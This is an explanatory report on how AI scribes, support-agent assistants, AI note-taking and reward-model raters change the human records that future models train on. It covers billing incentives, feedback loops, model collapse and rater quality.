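Copying saves time, but *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* points out that doctors can copy things that may have changed, such as examination findings. If a doctor listens to a patient's lungs on Monday and copies "lungs clear" into the next four notes, the record shows five examinations instead of one. A model trained on those notes may learn that patients' lungs rarely change. The developer could delete repeated sentences, but that would also remove the findings of a doctor who listened every day and heard the same thing.

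### A note is also a bill and a defence

American doctors bill an ordinary visit from a returning patient under one of five codes, from 99211 for the simplest to 99215 for the most complex. The data company Trilliant Health explains in *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* that new rules in 2021 based the choice of code less on the documented history and examination, and more on the difficulty of the doctor's decisions or the total time spent. This gave doctors an incentive to write more about their reasoning, even if the reasoning itself hadn't changed.

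Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, about how they edited AI-drafted notes. Twenty-five mentioned coding, legal or evidentiary reasons. One had to list every detail of the consent discussion for cancer treatment "just to be able to bill". A neurosurgeon made sure notes recorded how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers require this before they approve an operation. Another specialist had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", as legal protection in case the diagnosis turned out to be wrong.

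These additions can all be true, but a model trained on the notes learns most about the facts that somebody needed for payment or protection. When a patient recovers with physical therapy, the doctor has no operation to justify and may write little about the therapy. The model could then overestimate how often physical therapy fails.

### From a conversation to a draft

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation in the background and drafts the note. The share of surveyed clinicians who used AI for documentation or coding rose from 21 per cent in 2024 to 28 per cent in 2026, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office.

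In the pilot described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology*, the clinician asked everyone present for consent, pressed a record button in a phone app and stopped the recording at the end of the visit. The software then drafted a note from the conversation, usually in less than a minute. Stanford's system, described in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, sorts the text into four sections: the history of the illness, the physical examination, test results, and the assessment and plan. The doctor edits and signs the note, and a human coder or another program uses it to assign billing codes.

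Scribe software that works from sound alone misses whatever people do in silence. If a patient points to a knee and the doctor presses it and nods, the software has almost nothing to record. The doctor can add the finding afterwards or say it aloud.

### Saying it aloud

Eighteen of the 30 clinicians in Irvine told Guo and colleagues that they had changed how they communicated so the scribe would capture more. Ten said aloud what people would otherwise only show. When a patient pointed, for instance, one would say, "It looks like there’s a rash on your right arm". Another announced each step of a rectal examination, and some summarised the whole visit at the end.

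This is legibility work, and it was much more common among these clinicians than among people who tried the SpotMe assistant. But Guo and colleagues mostly recruited clinicians who had used the scribe in more than 50 visits, and anyone who disliked talking to it may have given up before then.

Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, studied 17 family doctors around Toronto. They watched five at work and asked the other 12 to walk them through how they used their scribes. Fourteen described scribes missing things that nobody had said aloud. One doctor had to tell patients, "You have to tell me where ‘here’ is because the microphone doesn’t understand." Most of the 17 still preferred to talk naturally and correct the note later. Clinicians in England were also divided, according to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic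 Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*. Some thought voicing their reasoning was good practice, while others found it disruptive.

Doctors also have good reasons to leave some findings unspoken. One doctor in Toronto told a patient she had a lump that needed investigation, and only later wrote that it was large and fixed to the chest. Another added that a patient had significant health anxiety only after the patient had left. Recordings may therefore lack the findings that worry doctors most, even when the notes contain them.

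Seven of the Toronto doctors suspected that patients hold things back too. Some patients asked for the scribe to be turned off, and some doctors didn't bring up using it in sensitive appointments, to avoid adding to a patient's stress. Like the pause button at Meta, these choices keep sensitive conversations out of the recordings more often than ordinary ones.

In surveys, the change patients noticed most was that clinicians paid them more attention. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 68 per cent said their clinician spent more time than usual speaking directly with them, and in *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, 27 of 39 said their doctor focused on them more. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, Shah, Murtagh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,202 Stanford patients, about 60 per cent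 of whom were 70 or older, and 70.1 per cent found the scribe helpful. The survey did not cover communication.

Ten of the 17 Toronto doctors thought that saying their findings and reasoning aloud helped patients understand their care. One said patients probably preferred an explanation to a doctor who wiggled their knee and said "huh". That is plausible, but the patient surveys don't test it. Guo and colleagues warn that doctors who use more medical jargon for the scribe could confuse patients.

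### What doctors change in a draft

Hospitals can keep both the AI's draft and the signed note, so researchers can measure what doctors changed. In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections by 241 clinicians in Irvine. Using a dictionary of 71,386 lay expressions and their clinical equivalents, they looked for sections where a lay term had disappeared and its clinical equivalent had appeared.

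They found such swaps in only 5.8 per cent of sections. "High blood pressure" became "hypertension" in ten sections. Some of the most frequent swaps, such as "therapy" to "treatment", hardly make a note more clinical. Doctors mainly shortened the drafts, cutting lay terms by 28.1 per cent and clinical terms by 29.1 per cent. Clinical terms made up 54 per cent of the total both before and after editing, so by this measure the notes did not become more clinical.

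The cuts still remove much of how patients describe their illnesses. In the history section, doctors deleted 43.5 per cent of the drafts' lay terms. These deletions help a model learn to write to other doctors, but make the notes less useful for training one that has to understand patients.

In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) looked for hedges, words that express uncertainty such as "likely" and "maybe", in 62,811 pairs of sections from two companies' AI scribes. About 90 per cent of sections had no edits to hedging. When doctors rewrote sentences, they added hedges in 4,803 sections where the replaced text had none, and removed every hedge in 3,135. Zhou and colleagues conclude that edits tend to make notes less certain.

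The evidence for this is weaker than those counts suggest, because the new text was longer than the text it replaced and the list of hedges included "or" and "if". In the sections with any hedges, the rate calculated from the paper's figures is about 5.5 hedges per 100 words before editing and 5.3 after, so the extra hedges may come from the extra words. But length can't explain the most common swap, from "likely" to "possibly", which doctors made 71 times, more than three times as often as the reverse.

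The interviews suggest two reasons for such edits. One clinician complained, "I say ‘possibly this’… and the AI writes it as if it’s definitive", so adding a hedge made the note more faithful to the conversation. The doctor who avoided writing "it's not lupus" added a hedge for legal protection. A developer training a model on these edits couldn't easily tell the two kinds apart, and might teach the model to sound unsure where doctors are confident. The interviews and both studies of edits come from overlapping teams in Irvine, and the two studies probably share some notes, so other hospitals may differ.

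### When the draft passes unedited

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, put 142 consultations through three commercial scribe products to find out what they write before a doctor intervenes. Some consultations were recorded, some were scripted, and none involved a real patient's record. Of the 565 drafts, 31.3 per cent contained at least one verified failure. Two of the scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where none could have taken place.

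AI models found and checked the errors, and were told to reject any they could reasonably defend. An independent clinician confirmed all 12 of the verified errors in a sample. But the share of notes containing a failure depends heavily on the review rules, ranging from 28 to 97 per cent in a sample. The main figure falls to 24.8 per cent if invented identities and dates are excluded, since a hospital's own records would normally supply those details.

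Doctors seem to rarely accept drafts without changes. Cho and colleagues analysed the habits of 207 clinicians and found that four left the counted terms unchanged in every section. But a doctor can shorten a draft and still miss an invented finding, especially at the end of a long day. Five of the Toronto doctors also said they remembered less about patients when they had not written the notes themselves, which would make errors harder to spot.

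If a doctor signs a note without catching an invented finding, other doctors may copy it into later notes, and a developer may treat the signed text as a human's work. An unedited note also lacks anything the doctor didn't say aloud, such as how a lump felt. Doctors who read enough drafts may also start to write like them. Researchers have studied this effect more closely among customer-support agents.

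Doctors' complaints to the vendor would be a poor substitute for their edits. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined comments that doctors in a large American hospital system submitted about individual drafts. Only 0.93 per cent of 50,123 visits had a written comment, and the comments came from 55 of 470 doctors, one of whom submitted 151. Medication errors were a prominent complaint, but the study can't show how common these errors are, because doctors often fix a mistake without reporting it.

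### Are the bills higher, and why?

Companies now market many scribes partly as a way to increase revenue. In 2025 the scribe company Ambience Healthcare advertised that its system "drives revenue-cycle performance", according to *Policy brief*, an article on what it calls the coding arms race.

*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on how AI scribes affect billing. It uses data on 1.2 million visits to 1,565 doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare changes in billing between doctors who adopted a scribe and those who did not. Adopters billed an extra 1.81 relative value units (the units Medicare uses to price doctors' services) a week, worth about $3,044 a year per doctor. Part of the increase came from seeing 0.80 more patients a week, and the rest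 came from slightly higher billing per visit.

Insurers did not reject more of the adopters' claims, but an insurer can pay a claim without reading the note. The study can't separate accurate coding from upcoding (billing for a more complex service than the doctor provided). Doctors also chose whether to use a scribe, and those who used one may have differed from the rest in other ways. The gain may be larger elsewhere. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites a Peterson Health Technology Institute report in which one health system gained $1,004 per provider per month, about four times the gain in this study.

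The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents insurers, estimates that AI coding tools cost its members $942 million over two years. It argues that patients can't really have become sicker, because treatment did not increase to match (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). The companies that sell the tools reply that doctors had under-documented their work for years. The insurers' evidence doesn't refute this. If doctors were already treating conditions they hadn't written down, fuller notes would raise bills without changing treatment.

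Trilliant Health also favours fuller recording as the explanation. In its study of six health systems that adopted scribes, the share of returning patients' visits billed at the two highest levels rose by 7 to 12 percentage points between 2018 and 2024. But the study had no comparison group, and the period includes the 2021 rule change and several years before scribes were common. Trilliant's earlier research found a similar rise across physician offices in general. The American Hospital Association (2026) attributes some of the change to new diagnostic coding systems, and accuses insurers of upcoding in the private Medicare plans they run.

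Almost everyone offering an explanation has money at stake. A fairer test would record visits, let doctors use a scribe for a random half of them, and have an independent coder choose a code from each recording. If the codes from visits with a scribe were closer to the independent ones, more complete notes would be the better explanation. Existing recordings could help with audits, but GAO notes that some scribes do not keep them.

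The date a clinic starts using a scribe matters for training data even if every new code is accurate. Suppose a clinic bills half its visits as complex before it buys a scribe and 60 per cent afterwards, though its patients are no sicker. A model trained on codes from both periods would wrongly learn that the patients' health had worsened.

### One complaint, from speech to training data

In an invented example, a patient points to the inside of the left knee and says, "It hurts here, and the pills don't help." The doctor names the location aloud, presses the joint without comment, says it's probably arthritis, and prescribes a different drug.

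| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Draft | Pain on the inside of the left knee. Pills do not help. Arthritis. Change medication. |
| Edited note | Medial left knee pain, tender to touch, not relieved by medication. Likely osteoarthritis. Low suspicion for torn cartilage. Change medication. |
| Billing codes | Left knee pain; visit code 99214 |
| Training example for a scribe | The transcript, paired with the edited note |

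The scribe captured the location only because the doctor said it. The word "likely" restores the doctor's "probably", which the draft had dropped. The coder lists pain instead of arthritis because the diagnosis is unconfirmed, so a model trained on the codes would not learn that the doctor suspected arthritis.

The most serious problem is that the training example includes "tender to touch", which is true but has no support in the transcript. A scribe trained on notes edited in this way would be rewarded for writing findings that nobody had spoken, and might begin to report tenderness whenever a patient complains of a sore knee. Such training might contribute to the invented telephone examinations, though Fox and colleagues did not study how the scribes were trained.

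### Who trains on the notes

NYU Langone Health in New York trained a language model called NYUTron on nearly a decade of inpatient notes, and the University of Florida trained another, GatorTron, on more than 80 billion words of clinical text. Both collections date from before ambient scribes were common, so they would reflect templates, copying and billing rules but few, if any, AI drafts.

It is less clear whether anyone trains on doctors' edits. Studies by Cho and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues compared drafts with signed notes, but do not report whether the scribes' makers learned from the differences. Guo and colleagues recommend "controlled learning from prior edits" as an improvement, but this doesn't show that Abridge, the scribe used in Irvine, already does it. GAO says that vendors' rules on keeping data vary.

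If vendors do train on edits, doctors who speak their findings aloud may be improving the data. If the doctor had said "that's tender when I press", the transcript would have supported the note, and the model would have learned to record what was in the transcript. The same habit would make the data worse for a model meant to learn how doctors talk to patients, since it might copy the running commentary even when no scribe is in use.

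Doctors can get this benefit without saying everything in front of the patient. Some of the Toronto doctors already dictate or type additions after the patient has left. If the software stored these additions with the transcript and marked them as the doctor's own, a developer could train a scribe on the complete evidence for each note, including the lump that the doctor would not describe aloud.

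## Support agents who learn from an AI trained on their colleagues

Assistants for customer-support agents suggest what to say next, unlike a scribe in a doctor's office, which writes up what people have already said. They learn what to suggest from other agents' conversations. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied one of these assistants at a large American software company. The company recorded its agents' chats, another firm trained a model on them, the model changed how agents worked, and the newer chats went into further training. Nobody has shown that the newer chats made a later model worse.

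### An assistant that favoured the best agents

The company sells business software to small firms, and its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. A chat lasts about 40 minutes, and agents spend most of that time finding out what is wrong. The best agents ask more questions before they offer a solution, so they waste less time on the wrong problem.

A separate AI firm built the assistant on GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI. It trained the model further on past chats, along with data such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long this took. It also gave extra weight to chats by top performers. For example, if top performers wrote a tenth of the chats and each of those counted three times, their chats would carry a quarter of the total weight in training. The aim was for the model to learn habits that agents can't easily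 put into words, such as when to ask another question or how to calm an angry customer.

The finished assistant followed each chat, suggesting replies and showing the agent links to internal documents. Agents could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. On topics with too little training data, the assistant displayed nothing.

Most agents who received the assistant got it in the autumn of 2020 or the following winter. Each needed a three-hour training session, and only two people gave these sessions, so members of the same team started at different times. In the average team, the share of agents with access grew from 5 per cent in October 2020 to 70 per cent by January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the delays to compare agents who had just received the assistant with agents who were still waiting or never got it. Managers decided who went first, which could have biased the comparison.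 A small pilot with random assignment gave similar results, but the researchers had no record of its control group and had to compare its users with all other agents.

### Who improved

With the assistant, agents solved 15 per cent more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent. New agents also learned faster. After two months with the assistant, they did as well as agents without it who had more than six months' experience.

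The most skilled fifth of agents solved no more problems per hour than before. They solved a slightly smaller share of the problems they took on, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant distracted these agents, or that the agents sent its adequate suggestions when they could have written something better.

A newer experiment supports the distraction explanation. In *Generative AI in Action*, Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some agents at Alibaba's shopping site Taobao an assistant that drafted a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. The weakest agents again gained the most. Among the top fifth, customer ratings fell and more customers came back with the same problem. But these agents used the assistant less than their colleagues and were more sceptical of it, so they probably weren't relying on it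 too much. Taobao agents handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat and answered more slowly in the later stages of a chat.

Under either explanation, a developer who trains an AI mainly on the best agents' chats now has slightly worse examples. But the gains among weaker agents may make the average chat a better example than before.

### What agents could do when the assistant failed

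Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured how similar agents' messages were. Software turned each agent's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then compared the lists on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same meaning). Without the assistant, the similarity between high- and low-skilled agents' messages was steady at 0.55. With it, the score rose to 0.61. That is a larger change than it looks, because even one agent's text from different months scored only 0.67. Low-skilled agents' writing changed more than top performers' did, which suggests that the low-skilled agents moved towards the top performers.

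Some of this convergence must come from agents sending the same suggestions. To find out whether they had also learned something, the researchers looked at technical failures that cut off the suggestions for minutes or hours. On 10 September 2020, for example, an engineer crashed the system while testing how much traffic it could handle.

During such failures, agents who had used the assistant finished chats roughly 15 to 25 per cent faster than they had before first receiving it. Agents cut off after one month with the assistant were not much faster than before, but those cut off after three months were. Agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start improved, while those who had mostly ignored them did not.

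This is good evidence that the agents learned. They are unlikely to have changed their behaviour just because they were being recorded, since the company recorded chats before, during and after the outages. The change came from the model and lasted while the model was briefly unavailable. But outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and the test covers only speed. The researchers did not measure whether novices still wrote like experts without suggestions on the screen, or whether they solved as many problems.

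If the agents' new skill lasts, a record of it is hard to call distorted, as with the bargaining players who kept to their new standards. The word fits better when the record contains suggestions that agents copied from the AI.

### What goes into the next training set

Agents followed 38 per cent of suggestions, copying them or typing something very similar. These replies enter the transcript as the agent's own words, so a model trained on the transcript learns partly from the earlier model's output. Top performers followed suggestions about as often as everyone else, and all groups followed more of them over time. Training that gives extra weight to top performers' chats therefore begins to favour the assistant's own phrases.

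A copied reply still contains some new information, because an agent judged it suitable and a customer reacted to it, but it is weak evidence of what the agent would have written unaided. The AI firm could tell copied replies from unaided ones, since it already compared messages with suggestions to calculate the 38 per cent. It could have given copied replies less weight in training, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not report whether it did.

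The customers' half of the transcript changes too. At Taobao, customers whose agents had the assistant wrote shorter and simpler messages, uploaded fewer pictures and more often replied with a brief yes. This may be pleasant for customers, but a model learning to diagnose problems from these chats would have fewer descriptions to work with.

So far there is no sign of harm at the software company. Agents who received a later version of the assistant gained as much in their first month as those who started with an earlier one. This is reassuring about the short run, when most of the training data still came from agents working without the assistant, but it can't show what happens after several years.

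In the long run, agents who follow an AI assistant's suggestions may find fewer new solutions. Suppose agents working without suggestions find a new solution in 1 of every 100 calls, or 100 in 10,000 calls. If they follow the assistant's suggestions in 60 per cent of calls, and those calls never produce a new solution, they would find only 40 in the remaining 4,000.

The result depends on that assumption, as the table shows.

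| Situation | New solutions in 10,000 calls |
|---|---|
| No assistant | 100 |
| Suggestions followed in 60% of calls, which yield nothing new | 40 |
| The same, but followed suggestions yield half as many as unassisted calls | 70 |
| Suggestions followed in 60% of calls, but all new solutions arise in the others | 100 |
| Assistant switched off in a random 10% of calls, followed in 60% of the rest | 46 |

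The fourth row is more plausible than it seems, because the software company's assistant made no suggestions on topics it had little data about, where new solutions are most likely. Agents also handle more calls with an assistant, but the extra calls can't make up for a loss as large as the one in the second row. At 40 solutions per 10,000 calls, agents would need 25,000 calls to find 100.

The loss also depends on how often agents find the same fix. If the 100 solutions are ten fixes, each found separately by ten agents, the chance of losing any one fix completely is 0.6 to the power of ten, or 0.6 per cent. If only one agent would have found each fix, 60 of the 100 would be lost. An assistant therefore does little damage to the record of common discoveries, but could remove most of the rare ones.

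### What an expert gets for a new solution

The software company's managers estimated that bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's pay. Agents earned them by meeting targets such as chats per hour or the share of problems solved. An expert who spends an extra ten minutes working out a better fix handles fewer chats per hour, but gives the AI firm an example that can help thousands of colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that an agent's productivity now includes the training data they produce, and that companies may need to pay for it. One manager told them that some contact centres already ask their best agents to review the assistant's suggestions and write better ones.

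*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) follows one such contribution through a company's systems. An agent rejects the assistant's reply to a customer in financial difficulty and writes one that grants an approved exception. The company stores both versions, and a quality team approves the agent's reply as a model answer. The two versions form a preference pair, a training example that marks one reply as better than another. Developers use many such pairs to adjust the assistant, and the changes carry over to its successor. By that point nobody can separate the agent's contribution from everyone else's or remove it. If the agent leaves, they lose access to the improved assistant, which the company keeps.

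Workers who understand that AI can learn from them may share less of what they know. In *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) showed 1,039 American workers one of two short videos about AI at work. Both described what AI can do, but only one explained that it can learn from recordings of employees. On an index of five questions, people who saw that version were 35 per cent more likely to say they would withhold knowledge from their employer, for instance by refusing to document their work or demonstrate it on camera. They also said more often that they would slow down or avoid monitored systems, but that difference could be due to chance.

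Those answers describe intentions. When the researchers asked people for actual permission to train an AI on the survey answers they had just given, the video reduced agreement by only about 3 per cent. People lose little by giving away a finished survey, so this probably understates how strongly they would guard a skill they earn their living from. Still, it is a reason not to read the 35 per cent as a forecast.

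*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied a choice closer to an ordinary decision at work. In the experiment, 61 professionals in sales, marketing, management and personnel handled a realistic problem, explained their reasoning and discussed it with simulated colleagues. Software then extracted reusable advice from what they had written. Thirty of 31 participants allowed its reuse when it was for other people, compared with 23 of 30 when it was for AI systems. The experiment was small, but the gap is unlikely to be chance. Those who hesitated worried about losing control of their knowledge or being replaced. Support agents at the software company had less choice about reuse, because their work consists of recorded chats.

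One possible remedy is to pay each worker for their data, and 70 per cent of the workers whom Cullen and colleagues asked wanted the right to sell it. The researchers' economic model suggests that workers who sell individually could earn little. Suppose two support agents know the same fix, and adding it to the company's AI assistant would be worth $1,000. The company needs to buy it from only one of them, so each undercuts the other and the price falls towards zero. Once the assistant can supply the fix, both agents are also easier to replace. In the model, workers do better if they own the data jointly and bargain as a group, though the model leaves out disagreements within the group.

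Recognition might work where small payments don't. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a registered trial at a large consulting firm that invited about 5,000 employees to train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half can earn recognition, better promotion prospects and intellectual property they can keep if they leave. The trial is due to finish in July 2027 and should show whether these rewards persuade people to sign up, but experts who do can still leave out their best techniques.

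### Model collapse and the case for keeping old data

A feedback loop can harm a model by leaving it short of new solutions. It can also cause model collapse, in which models that learn from earlier models' output get steadily worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models trained repeatedly on their own text produce less varied text, and eventually text that no longer resembles the original data.

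*RAG Collapse* (2026) explains the cause with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times without getting a 2, then weights a new die to match those rolls. The new die can never land on 2, and neither can any later die made from its rolls. Such losses are normal in small samples. In ten rolls of a fair die, at least one number is missing 73 per cent of the time. A fix that agents use in 1 of every 1,000 chats has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 chats. Language models add errors of their own because they never fit their training data perfectly.

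The die loses its 2 for good only because its maker throws away the earlier rolls. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers keep the earlier data. The researchers trained small language models on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set, and trained the next model on the result. When the new stories replaced the old ones, errors grew with each generation, and by the eighth, one model was producing invented words. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, errors stayed level or fell.

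They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. Let E be the error of the first model, which learned from real data. If each generation's data replace the last, the error after n generations is n × E. If the data accumulate, the error is at most

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds about 1.64 × E. After ten generations, the error is 10 × E with replacement and at most 1.55 × E with accumulation. The terms shrink because each new batch is a smaller part of a growing collection, so its mistakes count for less.

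This is a strong reply to the claim that collapse is inevitable. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the experiment, and the largest model had 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The reply was also weaker for images. In a repeat of the experiment with photographs of faces, errors still rose slowly even when data accumulated, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

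Whether the faces without glasses count as collapse depends on the definition. *Position* (2025), a paper on how researchers use the term, argues that the same results can count as collapse to one researcher and not to another. Keeping old data largely prevents collapse if the term means runaway error, but may only slow it if the term means the loss of rare material. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a different paper with the same main title, argue that such losses fall hardest on communities that have little data to begin with.

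*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) reports that the prevalence of AI text among top-ranked search results rose about fourfold between 2023 and 2025. It also cites 74 per cent of new web pages, but that figure is a projection and includes pages that AI only modified. Language models have still improved greatly since 2024, so AI text on the web has not caused the general decline that the replacement experiments might suggest. The web also differs from those experiments because many models learn from one another's text, rather than each learning only from the one before.

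A support desk is more like the experiments, since one assistant learns from chats that it helped to write. Its owner can also keep every chat from before the assistant arrived, which is an unusually good remedy. Those chats preserve the old fixes, including the rare ones, but they can't contain a fix for a fault that first appears in next year's software. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested their models against the original data, as if the world had stayed the same, so their result is reassuring about forgetting old fixes but not about whether agents will keep discovering new ones. Old chats can even do harm if they lead the assistant to keep recommending steps that no longer work.

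### Workers who imitate their own earlier writing

Keeping old human text is easy if somebody has stored it. Hardt's mathematics also relies on adding new human text, which requires a developer to know what people wrote themselves. That is becoming difficult in many jobs besides customer support.

*The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) analysed 1,250 interviews about AI at work that Anthropic's own AI had conducted. One participant teaches young children and writes daily observations about them for their parents. She gave an AI examples of her earlier observations, and it now writes new ones in her style. She doesn't tell her colleagues, and she worries that if she wrote one herself, "someone will notice the difference in quality".

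Van Nuenen and colleagues call this autoventriloquism, because she speaks through a copy of her earlier self. She used her old notes as a template and probably did not change the model's parameters, but the result is still a feedback loop with one person in it. If a developer later collected her observations, they would look like the work of one consistent human writer, even though the newer ones show how an AI extends her earlier way of describing children. A filter that looks for typical AI phrases might not separate the old notes from the new, especially since she deletes the dashes she thinks give the AI away.

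Others disguise AI text more actively. An administrator removes words they wouldn't use in speech and sometimes adds a grammatical mistake so that colleagues will think a person wrote the report. A technical writer has clients who want AI-assisted articles that detection software won't recognise. These people aren't thinking about training data, but they make it harder for a developer to measure how much new human-written text a collection contains.

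AI also changes the record when it takes notes on other people's work. A project lead at a software company said that colleagues take less part in meetings because they expect to get the AI's notes, and that some don't join at all. The notes sometimes leave out who agreed to do a task, or turn a passing remark into a task. When fewer people attend, fewer can correct these mistakes. When people skip meetings because an AI is taking notes, the recordings capture less of how a company really works than Haber hoped.

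People most readily hide how much they did or understood. Van Nuenen and colleagues used a language model to sort the interviews and found that people were fairly divided about letting AI obscure their own voice or the source of a text, allowing it in 464 cases and resisting it in 344. When AI hid their effort, attention or uncertainty, they allowed it in 822 cases and resisted it in only 50. For example, a medical student asks an AI the questions they are too nervous to ask a senior doctor. A record of the student's conversations with that doctor would contain confident answers but few of the earlier doubts, which a model meant to teach beginners would need.

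The interviews can't show how common these habits are. The participants came from websites where people do paid online tasks, and they described their own behaviour to an AI in 10 to 15 minutes. Two people who checked 50 of the interviews mostly agreed with how the language model sorted them, but agreed much less about whether workers could account for where a text came from. Still, the cases show why a firm can't assume that text is human because it came from an employee's account, or even sounds like that employee. Keeping each AI draft beside the final version, as hospitals can with scribes' notes, is more reliable, though the teacher and the administrator would have good reasons to avoid a tool that did this.

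## Raters and users whose judgements train reward models

People also shape AI by judging what it writes. Some are paid to compare its answers, while others press a thumbs-up button or accept a suggestion as they work. A reward model learns from these judgements to score new answers, and the developer trains a language model to earn high scores. A rater who picks the longer of two answers because there was no time to check them can therefore affect how the model answers other people. Most research on raters covers only the judgements they record, but user feedback on ChatGPT and on a coding tool is known to have reached models that people use.

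### From a choice to a score

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answer A is short and accurate. Answer B is twice as long and sounds more confident, but contains a mistake. A rater reads both and picks one.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, set out the usual way of turning such choices into scores. It relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a reward, r, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

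P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and it rises towards 100 as A's lead grows. If 70 per cent of raters choose A, the same formula gives a gap between the rewards of the natural logarithm of 0.70 / 0.30, or about 0.85.

The reward model is a neural network that takes a question and an answer and outputs r. Training adjusts it until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices that raters made. It can then score answers that nobody has rated. The developer trains the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Some developers now train the language model directly on the raters' choices, without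 a separate reward model, but the usual method for doing this aims at the same result.

With a weak penalty, training turns a modest majority among raters into near certainty in the model's answers. If β is 0.1 and the language model starts out equally likely to give either answer, a reward gap of 0.85 makes A about 4,800 times as likely as B. Users will hardly ever see B, even though three raters in ten preferred it. The developer wants this result if the majority is right.

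### Hurried raters

Let the 70 per cent be the rate for careful raters, who check both answers. Hurried raters go by length and tone, and choose the accurate short answer only 20 per cent of the time. If 40 per cent of the raters are hurried, the pooled rate is

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.50,

and the gap between the rewards is zero. The table shows what happens to the language model with other shares of hurried raters, again with a β of 0.1.

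| Hurried raters | Choices for the accurate answer | Reward gap | Accurate answers from the ideal trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 0.85 | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 45% | −0.20 | 12% |

Hurried raters do almost no damage when they make up 20 per cent or less of all raters. But when they make up between 40 and 50 per cent, a five-point change in the ratings makes the model give the wrong answer most of the time.

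These numbers are invented, but careless raters can be this common. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers paid 41 crowdworkers to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several, and had to disregard the work of 23 because of inattention and poor quality. Since they had to pay everyone, the cost per 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. The workers were not comparing chatbot answers, and the researchers caught the bad work before using it.

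Hurried rating can be harder to catch when there is no correct answer to check against. A company might keep the raters who agree most often with their colleagues. In the medicine example, two careful raters agree with each other on 58 per cent of comparisons (0.7² + 0.3²). Two hurried raters agree on 68 per cent, because they judge by length, which is easy to see. If half the raters are hurried, a hurried rater agrees with a random colleague 53 per cent of the time and a careful one 48 per cent. A company that dismissed the raters with the lowest agreement would therefore start with the careful ones. Test questions with known answers avoid this problem if a careful person wrote the answers.

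### What the job rewards

Raters often hurry because the job requires it. According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, people rating Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, sometimes had as little as three minutes for a judgement. Some of their guidelines included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." In *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, the sociologist Antonio Casilli (2025) quotes a later report in which someone who rated Google's AI through the contractor GlobalLogic described pressure to finish dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*, which excerpts the same report, adds that guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to apply them consistently.

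Android Authority reported that GlobalLogic's reviewers also had to judge answers outside their expertise. Google defended this by saying it wanted feedback on many aspects of an answer. That is reasonable, since a rater with no pharmacy training can still notice that an answer about a drug is confusing. But if the rater records only a choice between A and B, the developer can't tell whether the choice was based on the clarity of the writing or the accuracy of the dose.

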